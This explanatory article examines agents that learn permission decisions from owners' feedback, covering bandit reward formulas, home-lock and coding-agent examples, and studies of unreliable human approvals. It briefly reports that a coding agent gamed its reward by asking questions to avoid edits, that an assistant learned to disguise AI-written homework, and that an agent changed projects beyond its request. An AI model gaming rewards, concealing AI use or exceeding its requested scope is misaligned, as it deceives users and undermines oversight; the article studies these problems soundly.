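# Learning from an owner's decisions when human feedback is inconsistent, biased or wrong

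## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its owner's decisions?

An agent that learns from its owner's decisions is a program that makes choices on a person's behalf and adjusts later choices according to whether that person agrees. Researchers have built such agents to control access to home devices, decide which personal data to share, and set how often a coding tool should stop and ask its user. With this method, people don't have to write out rules, which most of them find hard. But the agent depends on the quality of the decisions it learns from, and people's decisions can be inconsistent from day to day, biased or wrong.

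Suppose a parent sets up a program to control the electronic lock on their front door. While the parent is out, a babysitter looking after two children sometimes uses a phone to ask the program to unlock the door. The program has to answer at once. Later that day, the parent reads the log and marks each answer as right or wrong, and the program uses those marks to bring its future answers closer to the ones the parent would give.

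The babysitter example comes from research on connected homes. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people online who should be able to use which functions of their household devices. A babysitter was one of the six kinds of person they asked about. In *Adaptive ABAC Policy Learning*, Karimi, Abdelhakim and Joshi (2021) designed a home access system that learns these permissions from feedback.

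The *agent* is the program, and the *owner* is the person it decides for, in this case the parent. A *case* is everything the agent observes about a request: who is asking, which device and function the request concerns, and circumstances such as the hour and the place. The function matters as much as the device because, as He and colleagues point out, a babysitter who unlocks the door from inside poses far less risk than one who sets a standing rule to unlock it whenever anybody rings. Both the agent and the owner make *decisions*, which are choices to permit or deny a request. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after its decision and tries to maximize over time. Here it is an *agreement reward*, positive when the agent's decision matches the owner's and negative when it does not.

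Computer scientists call a learner in this position a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them can find out what a machine pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before each play, and that the best machine may depend on it. The lock agent likewise sees a case, picks one action and observes only that action's reward. It has to *explore*, or sometimes choose the action that currently looks worse, to learn what reward it brings. A lock agent that explores can lock out a babysitter or let in somebody who should have stayed outside. Karimi and colleagues accept that some incorrect decisions are inevitable during learning, and suggest that a household keep its older access rules running meanwhile, or initially set sensitive functions to "deny".

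The reward reflects the owner's opinion of the decision, not what happened after the door opened. If a visitor stole a bicycle, the theft affects what the agent learns only if it changes the owner's mark in the log.

### Inconsistent, biased and wrong decisions

An *inconsistent* owner decides differently when the same case comes up again. On Monday at four, the babysitter asks to unlock the door from inside to take the children to the park. The agent permits it, and the owner marks the decision as right. On Tuesday at four, the babysitter makes the same request and the agent permits it again, but the owner, skimming the log on a crowded train, marks the decision as wrong. Nothing about the case has changed, and the owner could give no reason for the difference.

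An owner's decisions can easily look inconsistent when they are not, because an agent's record of a case is always incomplete. He and colleagues asked participants about eight circumstances that might affect a permission, including the time of day, who else is at home and how the person has recently used the device. They noted that the devices then on sale took account of almost none of these. If the owner had heard on Tuesday that a dangerous dog was loose in the street, the refusal would have made sense, but an agent that records only the hour, the role and the request would still have two identical cases with opposite answers.

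A *biased* owner errs in the same direction across a particular kind of case. Suppose the owner has told the babysitter to let the children's grandmother in whenever she visits, but gets nervous after dark and marks every unlocking as wrong, even for the grandmother. This owner is consistent, because every evening request gets the same answer. The errors all occur in the evening, and they are all *wrong denials*, in which the owner refuses what they should permit under their own instruction.

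A decision is *wrong* if it differs from the correct decision, even if it isn't part of a pattern. Suppose the babysitter has a Wednesday off, and someone else uses the babysitter's phone to open the door. The agent permits it, and the owner, who has forgotten about the day off, sees a familiar name in the log and agrees. The owner's decision is a *wrong permit*, because they would have refused if they had remembered the day off.

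These faults are detected in different ways. Inconsistency can be found in the log alone if it describes each case in enough detail. Detecting bias or a single wrong decision requires comparing the log with something outside it. An owner can be consistent and still be wrong every time. But if an owner permits a case one day and denies the same case the next, one of those decisions must be wrong by any standard that gives each case a single answer.

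### Wrong by what standard?

For many permissions, the natural standard is the owner's considered judgement, meaning what they would decide after stopping to think and taking into account everything they know. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems for AI agents, gives the example of a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule is wrong both for a traveller who books through a small specialist service and for one who never wants to share the details. A study by He and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement over whether a babysitter should have access to a doorbell, though neither side had misunderstood the device. Some participants found it useful to always allow access, while others were uncomfortable giving it to anyone outside the family.

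Other questions, such as whether the person holding the phone is the babysitter, have answers that do not depend on the owner. If a thief took the phone on an ordinary working day, the owner would have approved the request even after thinking hard about it, but the approval would still be wrong because the person was not the babysitter. Software offers a clearer example. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs the project's own tests on changes the developer has approved, and an approved change can still fail those tests.

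Rules and other people's interests are a further standard for judging the owner's decisions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a grant to an agent as part of the user's own authority, within the bounds of organisational policy, and add that resource owners also impose limits. Users cannot pass on permissions they do not hold. In the house, the limit might be a lease that forbids tenants to give out door codes, or the other parent's wishes. The babysitter also has an interest in being free to leave the building, whatever the owner thinks.

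The same decision can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose a courier arrives with a parcel and the babysitter asks to unlock the door. The owner has been waiting for the parcel, thinks it over and agrees. The decision is right by the owner's considered judgement. But one of the default policies that He and colleagues drew from their participants' answers bars visitors, including babysitters, from ever using locks, doors or cameras. The decision is wrong under that policy.

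The rule is open to dispute. The closest function to this one in the study was answering the doorbell, and two thirds of participants said that a babysitter should *sometimes* have access to it, largely because the parents are out when a babysitter is there. That figure comes from only about twenty people, since each participant judged just one of 22 functions. Still, it suggests that a sensible general rule can go against what many owners want in a particular case.

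A user may also refuse what most people accept. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that asks for a phone number to complete a booking. Most people regard sharing it as acceptable, but a user with a history of refusing such requests might well say no. An agent that follows the general norm would share the number, while one that follows this user's history would withhold it. Whether either agent is mistaken depends on whether it is judged by the general norm or by the user's history.

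### Predicting the owner, serving the owner and being right

People who build an agent that learns from its owner's decisions may want it to predict the owner's next decision, to give the owner what they want, or to make the correct decision. These goals are nearly the same when the owner is careful.

Suppose the owner who grows nervous after dark has a babysitter in the house, and the grandmother arrives at seven in the evening. The babysitter asks the agent to unlock the door. An agent built to predict the owner's decisions refuses, because the owner's past evening decisions all point to a refusal, and it receives full reward for refusing. But the owner has said that the grandmother should be let in, so unlocking the door is the correct decision under the owner's instruction. A friend standing in for the owner would also unlock it.

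An agent can also serve its owner and still decide wrongly. Suppose an owner wants the babysitter to stay in the house until the parents return, and would deliberately refuse every request to unlock the door from inside. An agent that refuses these requests predicts the owner accurately and does what the owner wants, but its refusals are wrong if the standard is the babysitter's interest in being free to leave. If the standard is instead the owner's considered judgement, serving the owner and deciding correctly are the same, and the only remaining gap is between that judgement and what the owner marks in the log.

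The three aims are sure to coincide only if the owner makes no mistakes. If each decision expresses what the owner wants and is also correct, an agent that predicts the owner perfectly is correct too, but it will also reproduce any mistake the owner makes. Karimi and colleagues do not address this. They aim to minimise unauthorised access by matching the owners' decisions, and they treat an owner's agreement as a sign that the agent decided correctly. Yet elsewhere in the same paper they warn that home users may write incorrect access rules. A fair defence is that judging one concrete request is easier than writing a rule for all of them, but owners can still misjudge a single request.

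A study of programmers gives evidence that a system can predict a person's decisions without knowing what the person wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from coding agents. Some interviewees said they approved familiar requests without much thought, out of habit or because a deadline was close. The researchers conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" do not, on their own, show that a person wants the system to make the same decision in future. A program that learned from those clicks might still predict the next one very well. Another interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others too. It stayed within its permissions but did more than the user had asked. These findings rely on what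 people remembered and chose to report, not on logs of their behaviour, though the participants had no obvious reason to make up their own inattention.

### Where such agents operate in 2026

Coding assistants are the steadiest source of owner decisions. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked the user for permission by default, and each request produces an approval or refusal that a program could learn from. Hedwig, a research prototype, records a developer's approvals, denials and corrections and updates a statistical model after each one. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about a more sensitive file after three denials. Hedwig learns when to consult its owner, which is narrower than learning what to decide.

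ARIEL, a privacy assistant built by Flemings and colleagues, decides whether to release its owner's personal data. It stores the owner's earlier judgements and checks whether one of them logically settles a new request. If the owner once let a bank have a full social security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the same bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. When no earlier judgement settles the request, ARIEL passes it to the owner. Its stated objective is purely predictive, to match the owner's prior decisions, so it reasons from an approval given by mistake in the same way as from a considered one.

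OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) presents the company's "dots" as assistants that learn what matters to a user. For instance, a dot may notice that a television the user bought has dropped in price, and start a refund request once the user approves. The owner still decides on each purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, in which case the owner would judge a purchase after it was made.

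## What does a reward for agreeing with the owner teach the agent?

An agent that maximises an agreement reward learns how often the owner permits each kind of request, and permits those the owner allows more often than a certain threshold. The sizes of the rewards and penalties determine that threshold. Neither the threshold nor what the agent learns depends on whether the owner is right. The home access system that Karimi and colleagues designed illustrates this well, because its reward formula is short enough to work through by hand.

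### From a request to a reward

Suppose the babysitter taps "unlock" on a phone. The household's central controller sends the agent the requested operation, unlocking, along with a set of *attributes*, which are labelled facts about the person, the device and the circumstances, such as "role: babysitter" or "time: afternoon". In one of the households that Karimi and colleagues invented for their tests, the role can be mother, father, child, babysitter or neighbour, the time is one of four periods of the day, and the location is one of four rooms.

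The system carries out the agent's decision at once and later converts the owner's mark in the log into a reward. If the owner leaves no mark, the system counts that as agreement.

Karimi and colleagues propose four starting points for the agent: general rules that most households accept, a few default settings from the owner, a default answer for each function based on its sensitivity, and the log of an older access system. When they compared these on one invented household, the general rules reduced the agent's early mistakes the most. General rules can also add knowledge that the owner lacks, but every later reward comes from the owner's feedback, so enough disagreement from the owner will override them.

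### The reward formula and its threshold

The agent and the owner each permit or deny, which gives four possible combinations. Each has its own weight, written here as a, b, c and d:

| | Owner permits | Owner denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent permits** | agreed permit: +a | wrong permit: −c |
| **Agent denies** | wrong denial: −d | agreed denial: +b |

"Wrong" here means only that the owner decided otherwise. If a device has several owners, the agent's reward r is the sum over all of them:

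r = Σ (a·AP + b·AD − c·WP − d·WD)

AP, AD, WP and WD stand for the four combinations in the table. For each owner, the one that applies equals 1 and the other three equal 0. With one owner and all weights set to 1, the agent gets +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement.

To see what the formula teaches, suppose a single owner permits a certain kind of request with probability p. The agent's average reward for each answer is then:

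permit: a·p − c·(1 − p)

deny: b·(1 − p) − d·p

Permitting earns more when the first line is larger than the second, which happens when:

p > (b + c) / (a + b + c + d)

With equal weights, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so the agent learns to give the answer the owner gives more often. If the household raises the penalty for a wrong permit, c, to 5 and leaves the other weights at 1, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75.

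Suppose the owner permits the babysitter's afternoon requests seven times in ten. With equal weights, permitting earns 0.4 on average and denying earns −0.4, so the agent permits. When c is 5, permitting earns −0.8 and denying still earns −0.4. The agent now denies all these requests, although the owner would permit most of them. A household might reasonably want this, because letting a stranger in usually does more harm than keeping a babysitter waiting.

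The four weights give a designer less control than they seem to, because the threshold depends only on how b + c compares with a + d. Raising the reward for an agreed denial to 5 has the same effect on the threshold as raising the penalty for a wrong permit to 5.

This result depends on the owner's habits, which p describes, and on the chosen weights, but not on which decision is correct. Suppose that in two households the owner approves nine in ten of the evening requests from the babysitter's phone. In the first, the babysitter is making the requests and has permission to go out. In the second, a teenager has borrowed the phone and the owner approves without looking closely. The two agents receive the same rewards and learn the same thing.

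Changing the weights cannot fix this. When the owner refuses the grandmother every evening, against their own instruction, p is 0 for those requests, and no set of positive weights lowers the threshold to 0. If the owner let her in one evening in ten, a penalty above 17 for wrong denials would make the agent let her in, with the other weights at 1. But the same four weights apply to every request, so the agent would also permit anything else the owner permits at least one time in ten, including requests the owner usually refuses for good reason.

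### Owners who disagree

Suppose a mother, a father and a grandfather all have a say in when the front door is unlocked. The babysitter asks to unlock it to take the children to the park. The parents would allow this, but the grandfather would refuse.

With all the weights at 1, permitting earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and denying earns −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the agent learns to side with the parents. If the penalty for wrongly permitting is 5, permitting earns 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 while denying still earns −1, so the agent learns to side with the grandfather. It does so whenever that penalty is above 3.

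The threshold from the single-owner case still applies, but p is now the average over the three owners. If two of the three would permit an action, p is about 0.67, which is above a threshold of 0.5 but below one of 0.75. So if a family of three sets a high penalty because it is worried about burglars, and this raises the threshold to 0.75, any one member can veto opening the door. In a family of five with the same weights, one objector couldn't block it, because four out of five is 0.8.

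Karimi and colleagues want the agent to match the owners' "collective" decisions, and their formula in effect gives each owner an equal vote. The reward is the same whether the grandfather is the only one who has remembered that the babysitter has the day off or he just dislikes the babysitter. A parent's view of who may take the children out counts no more than anyone else's. The formula is at least simple and open to inspection, and a designer could give some owners more weight. Every device in the experiments had one owner, so Karimi and colleagues did not test how the formula handles disagreement.

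### What the experiments measured

The experiments used logs of requests and decisions, with no people giving feedback. The only real log came from Amazon and recorded two years of employees' requests for access to company resources. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of public real-world datasets among the field's open challenges.

For the other logs, Karimi and colleagues wrote three sets of access rules by hand and generated three more at random. A program applied the rules to every combination of attributes and recorded the decisions, producing logs of about 5,000 to 200,000 requests. The agent worked through each log one request at a time and received a reward for matching the recorded decision. All four weights were 1. The *loss* is the share of the agent's answers that differed from the log, including mistakes it made while still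 learning.

Karimi and colleagues compared four bandit algorithms, which differ mainly in how they explore:

- *Epsilon-greedy* usually picks the answer that looks best, but picks at random in a small fixed share of cases.
- *Explore-first* does all its exploring at the beginning, then sticks with what it has learned.
- *Bagging* trains several versions of the agent on different random samples of the data and draws its answer from theirs.
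- *Online cover* explores with the help of a small set of candidate strategies.

Karimi and colleagues also ran a supervised learner, which receives the recorded decision for every request, regardless of its own answer. The table shows each method's loss on the complete logs, with the best settings they found.

| Log | Epsilon-greedy | Explore-first | Bagging | Online cover | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
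| Amazon | 6.5% | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Handwritten rules 1 | 16% | 20% | 13% | 11% | 14% |
| Handwritten rules 2 | 13% | 17% | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Handwritten rules 3 | 7% | 10% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rules 1 | 15% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| Random rules 2 | 11% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Random rules 3 | 12% | 11% | 7% | 6% | 7% |

Online cover did at least as well as the supervised learner on all six invented logs and came close on Amazon's. Karimi and colleagues call the Amazon result very impressive because a bandit learns the reward only for the answer it gave. This is less of a handicap when there is one owner and only two possible answers. An owner who disagrees with a permit must have wanted a denial, so each reward also reveals the reward the other answer would have received. General-purpose bandit algorithms do not assume this link, but an agent built for this task could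 use it.

In another test, the recorded decisions switched from one set of handwritten rules to another after 5,600 requests. Every algorithm's loss rose slightly, then fell as the algorithm adapted, and online cover adapted fastest. Adapting is useful when a household changes its mind for a good reason, but an agent rewarded only for agreement would adapt just as readily if the owner's decisions had become worse.

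None of these experiments tested what an agent learns when the owner makes mistakes. In the invented logs, the same rules determine the owner's decisions and the correct ones, so an agent that agrees with the owner is always right. The people who handled requests at Amazon may well have made mistakes, but the log records only their decisions. If one of them wrongly granted a request and the agent refused it, the agent's loss went up.

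Karimi, Abdelhakim and Joshi had run a test of this kind in an earlier paper with Maryam Aldairi, *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020), which presents a method for extracting rules from a finished log. When they reversed a random 10% of the recorded decisions, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.9% on an invented university's log and from 85% to 72% on an invented hospital's. The 2021 paper on learning from owners includes no such test, although Karimi and colleagues doubt there that home users can write correct access rules.

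### An agent that always permits

The Amazon result looks much weaker when compared with an agent that permits every request. OpenML's *amazon_employee_access* (2022), a page in a public dataset repository, lists 32,769 requests in the log. Amazon granted 30,872 of them and denied 1,897, or 5.79%. The agent that permits everything would therefore have a loss of 5.8% without using any attributes.

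That equals the best bandit results and beats the other two. The supervised learner, at 5.5%, made only about a hundred fewer mistakes over the whole log. The 2020 paper, *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs*, has the same problem. It reports an accuracy of 94% and an F-score of 97% on the Amazon data, and always permitting gets the same scores. The F-score combines the share of the agent's permits that were right with the share of requests it should have permitted that it did permit.

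Explore-first did best on the Amazon log when it explored for only ten requests, which also suggests that the agent learned little. Ten requests from this log contain, on average, fewer than one denial, so they provide almost no information about which requests to refuse in a company with more than 7,000 resources.

The equal losses give no evidence that the bandits learned to tell good requests from bad ones. They do not prove that the bandits permitted everything, because an agent that refused some requests correctly and others wrongly could end up with the same total. The task may have been very hard with the attributes available. When *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) plotted a sample of Amazon requests so that similar ones appeared close together, the granted and denied requests overlapped heavily.

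The invented logs give better evidence of learning. On the third set of handwritten rules, explore-first again did best with ten exploratory requests, with a loss of 10%. Online cover had a loss of only 3%, so it must have learned something that explore-first could not learn from its first ten requests.

If owners permit nearly everything, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that an agent can make the decisions that matter. Karimi and colleagues suggest that an administrator wait until the loss falls below a chosen threshold, such as 15%, before relying on the agent. An agent that always permits would meet that threshold on the Amazon log from the first day, even though it would permit every request that Amazon refused.

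Reporting the two kinds of error separately would reveal the problem. Judged against the log, the always-permit agent makes no wrong denials but wrongly permits all 1,897 requests that Amazon denied. Unequal weights would also help. With all weights at 1, always permitting earns an average of 0.88 per request, compared with 1 for an agent that matches every decision. Raising the penalty for wrong permits to 5 lowers the always-permit average to 0.65. Both fixes still treat Amazon's logged decisions as correct, so neither would reveal a request that Amazon permitted but should have refused.

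### Learning from accepted code

Some coding tools already learn from their users' decisions on a large scale. Tab, a model made by the code editor company Cursor, predicts and suggests a programmer's next change. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or carry on typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company turns these choices into rewards. At the time, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and collecting data from a new version for the next training step took about two hours.

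In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The logic is the same as for the door lock, except that showing nothing always earns 0, even if the programmer would have welcomed the suggestion. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

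The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate. These figures don't show that the accepted code was any better, since a programmer can accept a suggestion with a bug in it.

GitHub had a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code, which catches suggestions that programmers accept and soon delete. Before release, GitHub also checks whether code with the suggestions in it builds and passes tests, which can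 fail a suggestion that a programmer would have accepted.

An agent may also find a way to avoid the owner's judgement. Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code on request, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing began to fall sharply. The team noticed and changed the reward. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but this reward encouraged it whenever an edit seemed likely to displease the user.

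### Learning from replies and corrections

An agent can learn more from a user's reply than from a mark for agreement. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on what happened after each of its responses. A second language model, the judge, reads the response and the user's next message, then gives a score of +1, −1 or 0. The judge is told to treat thanks or moving on to something else as a good sign, and a request to redo or change the work as a bad one. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a short hint, and training pushes the assistant towards what it would have written if it had seen that hint.

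In the main test, another language model played the users, and the tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. One simulated user was a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written and asked for changes whenever the assistant used bold text, numbered lists or a boxed final answer. Another was a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A third was a teacher who wanted warm comments such as "well done!"

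Training counted as successful once the assistant's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. This took about 10 sessions on average when the three users shared one model, and 15 when each had their own. The assistant had clearly adapted to what its users asked for, but success did not depend on whether the homework was right or the grades were fair. The assistant earned a higher reward the better it hid the use of AI, and the student's school would probably object to what it had learned.

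When an agent's task has a checkable result, Wang and colleagues add a reward for a correct result to the judge's scores for individual steps. In a test on competition mathematics with software tools, the agent reached an accuracy of 0.25 with both rewards, compared with 0.19 with the outcome reward alone.

A different approach is to store what the owner says as a written note. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) present PAHF, a system that keeps a separate memory for each user. If an instruction is ambiguous and the memory has nothing relevant, the agent asks before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it adds a note or rewrites an old one. In their example, Kate says her favourite drink is Coke. The agent later brings her a Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains she prefers tea then. When her taste changes to coffee, another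 correction updates the memory.

A single correction can change the agent's next decision, whereas a bandit usually needs several rewards to change its answer. Liang and colleagues prove that when preferences change, an agent that never receives corrections after acting can keep making mistakes for as long as it runs. If each correction reveals the right action, an agent that updates at once makes about one mistake per change.

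Their experiments support this. In a simulated household with 40 users, the researchers changed the users' preferences, let the agents adapt, and then tested them without feedback. PAHF succeeded on 68.8% of the tasks. An agent that could ask questions before acting but received no corrections afterward succeeded on 35.7%, less than the 44.8% for an agent with no memory. It was confident in its notes about the old preferences, so it rarely asked.

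PAHF also defines error better than the home access system does. An action is wrong if it differs from the best action under the user's true preferences, regardless of what the user said. But the simulated users' corrections came from the same profiles that defined those preferences, so the experiments did not include users who misremembered or misjudged what they wanted. If a real owner gave a mistaken correction, PAHF could store it as a note and follow it in later tasks until the owner noticed.

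## How often are people's decisions inconsistent, biased or wrong?

The simulated owners in the experiments by Karimi, Liang and their colleagues never misjudged a request, but real people often do. They approve dangerous commands after a run of harmless ones, and they may well answer a finely balanced question differently when it comes up again. How often this happens depends heavily on how hard the decision is and how many others came before it.

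### Sharing data that a task does not need

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to train an imagined personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions. Each question described a task, such as booking a flight, and listed the pieces of personal data that the assistant would pass to a tool if allowed. For each piece, the participant could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it.

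In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need. The researchers had listed in advance what each tool required and judged participants' decisions by that list. By this standard, sharing unneeded data is a wrong permit and withholding needed data is a wrong denial.

The study gave participants good reason to be careful. It began with questions about privacy, and every permission question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. But nobody decided correctly on every item, and only 18.7% of participants did so on at least 90% of them. Just 3% never over-shared and 8.9% never under-shared, though each person judged dozens of items and a single slip was enough to exclude them from these groups. The frequency of over-sharing is a better guide to the scale of the problem, and nine in ten participants over-shared on at least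 15.4% of the requests they saw.

The errors were biased and not just random, because their direction depended on the kind of data. Participants over-shared the name of an online workspace 88.9% of the time. They withheld a social security number in about 46% of cases, although some of those refusals may have been preferences rather than mistakes. They made the right decision about meeting details 98.4% of the time.

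Participants also tended to go along with the assistant's own errors. When it presented unnecessary data as necessary, they shared the data on 78.2% of the occasions when they believed it was necessary, and on about 38% of the occasions when they realised it wasn't. Misunderstanding the task therefore explains many of the wrong permits but not all of them. The excessive requests did make some people more cautious. The share of participants who chose "never share" at least once was 68% when the assistant asked only for what it needed and 78.8% when it asked for too much.

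About 85% of participants either shared everything or withheld everything when the questions concerned entertainment or the smart home. That proportion fell to 49–56% for work, health and social life, and to 32–44% for shopping, finance and travel. Wu and colleagues call these decisions consistent and take the pattern as a sign that a program could predict them. But each decision was about a different piece of data, so the figures don't measure how often an owner contradicts themselves when the same request is repeated. Uniform decisions can also be wrong, since someone who shares whatever the assistant asks for will over-share whenever it asks for too much.

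This study didn't put anyone's real data at risk, and people might guard an actual passport number more closely than an imagined one. They might also be less careful in daily life, without a warning attached to every question.

### Predicting what people will share

Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict these decisions. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions and a description of the user, including their age, education and attitude to privacy. A second component finds users with similar histories and suggests what those users would do. The program matched 85.1% of users' decisions, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest. These figures measure agreement with the user, so a prediction that reproduces someone's over-sharing counts as correct.

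A program that always predicted "share" would have scored 69.3%, because users had approved 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test. The full program clearly beat that, but without the user's earlier decisions it scored only 66.9%, so predicting from someone's age and general attitudes was less accurate than assuming they would say yes. Adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised the score to 77.7%. Most of the improvement came from the individual's own record, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to learn from its owner.

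The test was easier than the task a deployed agent would face because it included only decisions that users had marked "always" or "never". It left out those where users wanted the assistant to ask again, which made up more than half of their answers. The 85.1% therefore covers only the decisions that users were most willing to make permanent.

Accuracy also varied greatly between users. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users whom the program predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth whom it predicted worst. For one user it was only 49%. This person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. That pattern is sensible, but the program had probably applied the person's habits in one group of domains to the other. Low accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that an owner is inconsistent.

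### Approving out of habit

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so neither figure shows that users are making mistakes.

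Anthropic argues that many users approve these requests without reading them, because users reject only 3% of the requests but 39% of Claude Code's plans for a piece of work. Users are evidently willing to say no to the agent. But they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a clumsy design, so the gap between the two rates can't measure carelessness.

Anthropic got more direct evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it.

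Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it about 5% of the time. This difference is consistent with repetition wearing down attention. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached their fiftieth request may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

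Anthropic published these figures to support its own product. It was making "auto mode", which replaces most permission requests with an automated check, the default for many customers, and it reports that this check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of requests, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers protect their own work. Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

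Anthropic's evidence from real work is less direct. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because all the sessions were flagged, neither figure measures how common such actions are in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

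Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If that is true, they should make mistakes less often when the consequences are worst. Most testers failed when planted commands tested this kind of vigilance, but people doing paid test work may not behave like developers at their jobs.

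The problem also appears among non-programmers and in research done outside companies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. In a third group, an AI model reviewed the actions.

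The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. In this group, 148 of the 245 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them with their approval. People who judged every action individually did better but still let through roughly 40% of the excessive actions. An action counted as excessive if it went beyond the task that Yan assigned, but some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

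### Answering the same question twice

Researchers have to ask people the same question more than once to measure inconsistency. The best evidence comes from moral choices and opinion surveys, not permission requests, so it can only suggest how consistent an owner would be.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their details to make repeats harder to recognise. For each repeated pair, they counted how often a person departed from their most frequent answer.

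In the larger of two experiments, the analysis covered 52 participants who chose repeatedly between the same pairs of patients. Three pairs were easy, and almost everyone chose the same patient. People departed from their usual answer on these pairs at most 1% of the time. On three other pairs, which divided the participants, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

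Haste does not seem to explain this, because on the divisive pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to details such as years on the waiting list. The closer the two patients' scores were under a person's own weights, the less consistent that person's answers were. People can evidently be inconsistent because they are thinking about a hard case, as well as because they have stopped thinking about routine ones.

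A larger experiment on the same kind of choice produced similar results. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and the rates were again higher for harder pairs. The participants were not doctors and their choices affected no real patients, so they had less reason to settle on a firm view than someone who makes such decisions for a living.

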